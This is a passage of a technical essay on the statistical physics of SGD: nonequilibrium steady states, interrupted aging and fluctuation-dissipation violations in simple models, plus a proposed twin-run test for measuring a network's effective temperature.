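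It also peaked at an intermediate batch size, which Mignacco and Urbani found surprising. The peak is probably due in part to their update rule, which sums the gradients in a batch without dividing by its size. If each example enters the batch with probability $b$, the variance of this choice is $b(1-b)$, which vanishes both for very small batches and for the full dataset. Standard SGD averages the gradients, so small batches make it noisier.

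The same rule affects any comparison with the posterior. When a batch holds a tenth of the data, the average gradient from the data is a tenth of its full size, so the matching posterior would have a temperature of 0.1. If their loss is read as a negative log-likelihood, an effective temperature of 0.015 is about a seventh of what it should be to match that posterior.

Mignacco and Urbani call the state a nonequilibrium steady state, even though its straight line looks like equilibrium. The earlier pair of circulating weights, with curvatures 1 and 2, shows how both can be true. Each weight's plot is a straight line with $T=1$, and so is the average of the two plots. The current appears only when we push one weight and measure the other's response. The correlation between the first weight now and the second weight a time $t$ later is $\tfrac13 e^{-2t}$. By the theorem, a unit push on the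 first weight should therefore eventually move the second by $\tfrac13$, but the second weight doesn't move.

Averaging can also hide temperature differences, but only between directions that relax at the same rate. If fast directions are hotter than slow ones, the averaged plot bends. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the apparent temperature would start at 0.0025 and fall to 0.00005 as the steep direction stopped contributing. The straight line in Mignacco and Urbani's model is therefore evidence that temperature doesn't depend strongly on relaxation rate there, but the steady state could still have currents.

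They also studied persistent SGD, in which each example stays in the batch, or out of it, for a random length of time. The plot was then curved at short times and became straight only after the examples in the batch had been replaced. The curve comes from noise that is correlated over time, not from glassy behavior, since the loss still has only one minimum. Ordinary shuffling also correlates the noise over time, though in a different way, so a bend at times shorter than an epoch would be hard to interpret in a real training run.

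When the network can fit every example, the effective temperature falls to zero, as it did in the 64-channel network described earlier. Here the loss is exactly zero once the network classifies every example with a sufficient margin, so training stops.

### Interrupted aging

The loss in that model has no competing minima, so the model can't show how SGD behaves in a glass. Kamali and Urbani (2023) used a glassy loss in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*. The task is to recover a hidden list of numbers from measurements, each a random quadratic combination of those numbers. Only the hidden list and its negative fit the measurements perfectly, and the loss has many poor minima that trap training when there are too few measurements.

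When the number of measurements is close to the minimum needed, training has two stages. It first settles into a state only weakly related to the hidden signal, and much later it leaves that state and finds the signal. During the first stage, gradient descent and Langevin dynamics age, meaning that their statistics keep changing with the waiting time. SGD does not age, because its noise drives the system into a state whose statistics no longer depend on the waiting time.

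Mignacco and Urbani had suggested why this might happen. A glass ages because it keeps settling into more stable arrangements, where it moves more slowly. Steadily deforming the glass breaks up those arrangements and stops the aging, and mini-batch noise may do the same to the weights. In a 2023 talk, *Statistical physics of stochastic gradient descent*, Urbani described the result as a "non-equilibrium stationary state with interrupted aging".

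The driving helped SGD recover the signal. Kamali and Urbani fitted a power law to the recovery times and extrapolated to the number of measurements per unknown at which these times become infinite. This threshold was 2.28 when each step used the full dataset and 1.84 when each step used a tenth of it. The thresholds depend on the fit, but SGD also recovered the signal faster than full-batch training in every direct comparison.

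Interrupted aging seriously complicates the waiting-time test. SGD may show no aging because its noise holds the system away from equilibrium, while Langevin dynamics on the same loss would still be aging. In that case, SGD's steady state is no evidence about whether a sampler could reach the posterior in a reasonable time. The steady state is also temporary in this model, because SGD eventually leaves it and reaches the solution, so waiting-time curves that show no aging can reflect a long pause in training.

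### Pushes that never fade

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, found a sharp failure of the theorem in a model with no glass at all. They studied linear regression without weight decay, with $\alpha$ weights per training example, random Gaussian inputs and noisy targets. In the limit of a very large model, the theorem holds if $\alpha$ is below 1 and fails if it is above 1. Above 1, the effect of a brief kick doesn't die away. A fraction

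$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

of it remains forever, which is half at $\alpha = 2$.

The fraction comes from counting directions in weight space. The model has $\alpha N$ weights, and $N$ examples constrain at most $N$ directions. In the other $(\alpha-1)N$ directions, the loss on every example is flat, so nothing brings the weights back after a kick. A kick to a typical weight has a fraction $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ of its squared length in those directions.

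The smallest case is the earlier model with one training example and two weights, which must add up to 2. After training has finished, a kick raises the first weight by 1. The sum is now too large by 1, and gradient descent corrects this by lowering each weight by $\tfrac12$. The first weight ends up $\tfrac12$ above its old value and the second $\tfrac12$ below, so half the kick to the first weight remains, as the formula predicts for $\alpha=2$.

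Under a constant push, the weights drift along the flat directions at a steady speed. The integrated response then grows without limit while the correlation stays constant, so the plot turns vertical. Li and Goldenfeld call this broken ergodicity because where a run ends depends on where it started. A population of runs can still sample the posterior exactly, as happens in the noiseless linear models described earlier.

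The result for $\alpha$ below 1 is less informative about SGD than it sounds. Li and Goldenfeld let the learning rate go to zero, and in that limit random batches only slow training down. The temperature in their version of the theorem is half the mean-square distance between the starting weights and the true ones, whatever the batch size. It comes from the random start, as a single direction of curvature $\lambda$ shows. A starting error of variance $v$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Adding up the product of the errors at times $t$ and $t+\tau$ over the whole run gives

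$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda(t+\tau)}\,dt = \frac{v}{2\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

which is the correlation function of Langevin dynamics at temperature $v/2$. Full-batch gradient descent would therefore satisfy the relation equally well. The simulations in their main text check the predicted training and test errors, which agree closely, but not the theorem.

Their title credits broken ergodicity with good generalisation, which their own formula only partly supports. If $D$ is the variance of the noise in the targets and $v$ is the starting mean-square distance per weight, the final test error for $\alpha$ above 1 is

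$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,v + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,D.$$

The first term contains the memory of the starting weights and increases the error as $\alpha$ grows. The error falls beyond the threshold only because the second term shrinks, as the model fits the noise with smaller changes to its weights. With very many weights per example, the error returns to $v+D$, its value before training.

Weight decay removes the permanent memory. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, every direction curves upwards by at least $\gamma$, so the loss has a single minimum and a kick along a formerly flat direction fades as $e^{-\gamma t}$. The sharp transition at $\alpha = 1$ becomes smooth. However, at a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the fading takes about 20,000 steps, so the kick would seem permanent in a shorter experiment.

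Even after the weights stop depending on where they started, SGD doesn't obey the theorem. Mini-batch noise has no component along directions that no example constrains. At a positive learning rate, the weights therefore keep fluctuating in the constrained directions but come to rest in the others, where their response to a push is still $1/\gamma$. The unconstrained directions have a temperature of zero, whereas the posterior there is as wide as the prior.

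### Measuring the response of a network

These calculations rely on models simple enough to solve, but one can run the same test on a real network by training a slightly perturbed copy of it.

1. Train at fixed settings until the waiting-time curves coincide, and save the weights.
2. Choose a set of perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ in weight space, such as the directions of highest curvature and some random ones.
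3. Continue training the network as before. Train a twin from the same saved weights, on the same batches in the same order, with the random linear term $-\sum_k h_k\,(e_k\cdot\theta)$ added to its loss. Each $h_k$ is $+h$ or $-h$ with equal probability.
4. After a time $t$, divide the difference between the two networks along $e_k$ by $h_k$. Repeat with fresh signs and average, which cancels the effects of the pushes in other directions. The result is the integrated response $\chi_k(t)$.
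5. In the unperturbed run, measure the mean-square displacement along $e_k$ over the same length of time. Half of it equals $G(0)-G(t)$, so dividing that half by $\chi_k(t)$ gives the temperature.
6. Repeat the comparison for pairs of directions, pushing along one and measuring along the other.

In equilibrium, the temperature is the same for every direction, every pair and every $t$. For the posterior, it also equals $1/N$.

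In the example with $A = C = \mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, $\eta=0.001$, $B=10$ and $N=1000$, a constant push $h$ moves the minimum by $h$ divided by the curvature. The test would therefore measure a final response per unit push of 1 in the shallow direction and 0.01 in the steep one.

| Curvature | Variance under SGD | Final response | SGD's temperature | Posterior's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
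| 1 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The plot for each direction is straight, so testing either direction alone would suggest that SGD is in equilibrium with the actual loss. Only comparing the two directions shows that SGD is in equilibrium with a round bowl here. The test can detect this because the push changes the actual loss. A test for circulating currents could not detect it. The preconditioned SGD of Mandt and colleagues would give 0.001 in both directions, provided the push goes through the preconditioner with the rest of the gradient.

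For plain SGD near a single minimum, this test can rule out a tempered posterior, which the theorem can't do in general. Plain SGD has no extra force like the one that turned the rotating cloud. On average it moves straight down the slope, so if the loss is quadratic, the final response is the inverse Hessian $A^{-1}$ whatever the noise. The theorem then requires the covariance of the weights to be $TA^{-1}$, the same as for a tempered posterior. If the measured covariance differs from this in any direction or pair of directions, SGD isn't sampling a tempered posterior in that basin. If it matches in all of them, the covariance is right there, but other basins remain untested.

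### Averaging, cost and chaos

Training the pushed and unpushed copies on the same batches greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure the shift. In the example, a push of 0.001 shifts the shallow weight by 0.001, while the noise spreads it by about 0.007. Two copies trained on different batches would typically differ by 0.01 even without a push, so measuring the shift to within 10% would take about 10,000 pairs. With the same batches, the noise cancels exactly if the loss is quadratic and every batch has the same curvature, so one pair is enough. In a real network, the curvature varies between batches, so the noise cancels only partly.

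Measuring the fluctuations then takes the most compute. Estimating a variance to within 10% takes a run of about 200 relaxation times, which is 200,000 steps in the shallow direction of the example but only 2,000 in the steep one. Directions with almost no curvature relax too slowly to measure, and the posterior has most of its width in those directions. Each twin also takes as much compute as continuing the original run, which for a large language model would limit the test to short times and a few directions.

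The network may also change during the test. Dong found that the strength of dropout noise, which comes from randomly switching off units during training, differed by a factor of 72 between small transformers that had learned a task and those still on a plateau. A temperature from one stage of training may therefore be wrong for another. If the network uses dropout, both twins need the same units switched off at each step, for the same reason that they need the same batches.

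The comparison could fail if training is chaotic. In a bowl, twin runs on the same batches stay close, but on a more complicated loss a small difference between them may grow exponentially. If it doubles every 100 steps, it grows about a thousandfold over the 1,000 steps that the shallow weight needs to respond, and swamps the response. A smaller push doesn't help, because the response shrinks by the same factor. Once the twins are as far apart as two ordinary runs, sharing batches no longer helps, and only an average over many pairs can recover the response.

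Some checks that take little compute can detect this. A third copy with the opposite push should move by the same amount in the opposite direction, and halving the push should halve the response. A copy with no push should stay identical to the original. If it doesn't, rounding errors or differences in the order of arithmetic are acting as small pushes, and they limit how small a useful push can be.

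One can apply the same test to the network's outputs instead of its weights by adding $-h f(x)$ to the loss, where $f(x)$ is one output for a fixed test input $x$, and comparing the change in the average output with the output's spontaneous fluctuations. The theorem has the same form for any such quantity, so at temperature $T$ the average output should eventually change by $h/T$ times the output's variance. This version suits networks whose weights drift along flat directions forever, since their outputs may still settle into a steady distribution. Testing pairs of inputs as well would show whether the outputs fluctuate together as the posterior over functions requires, at least near the saved weights.
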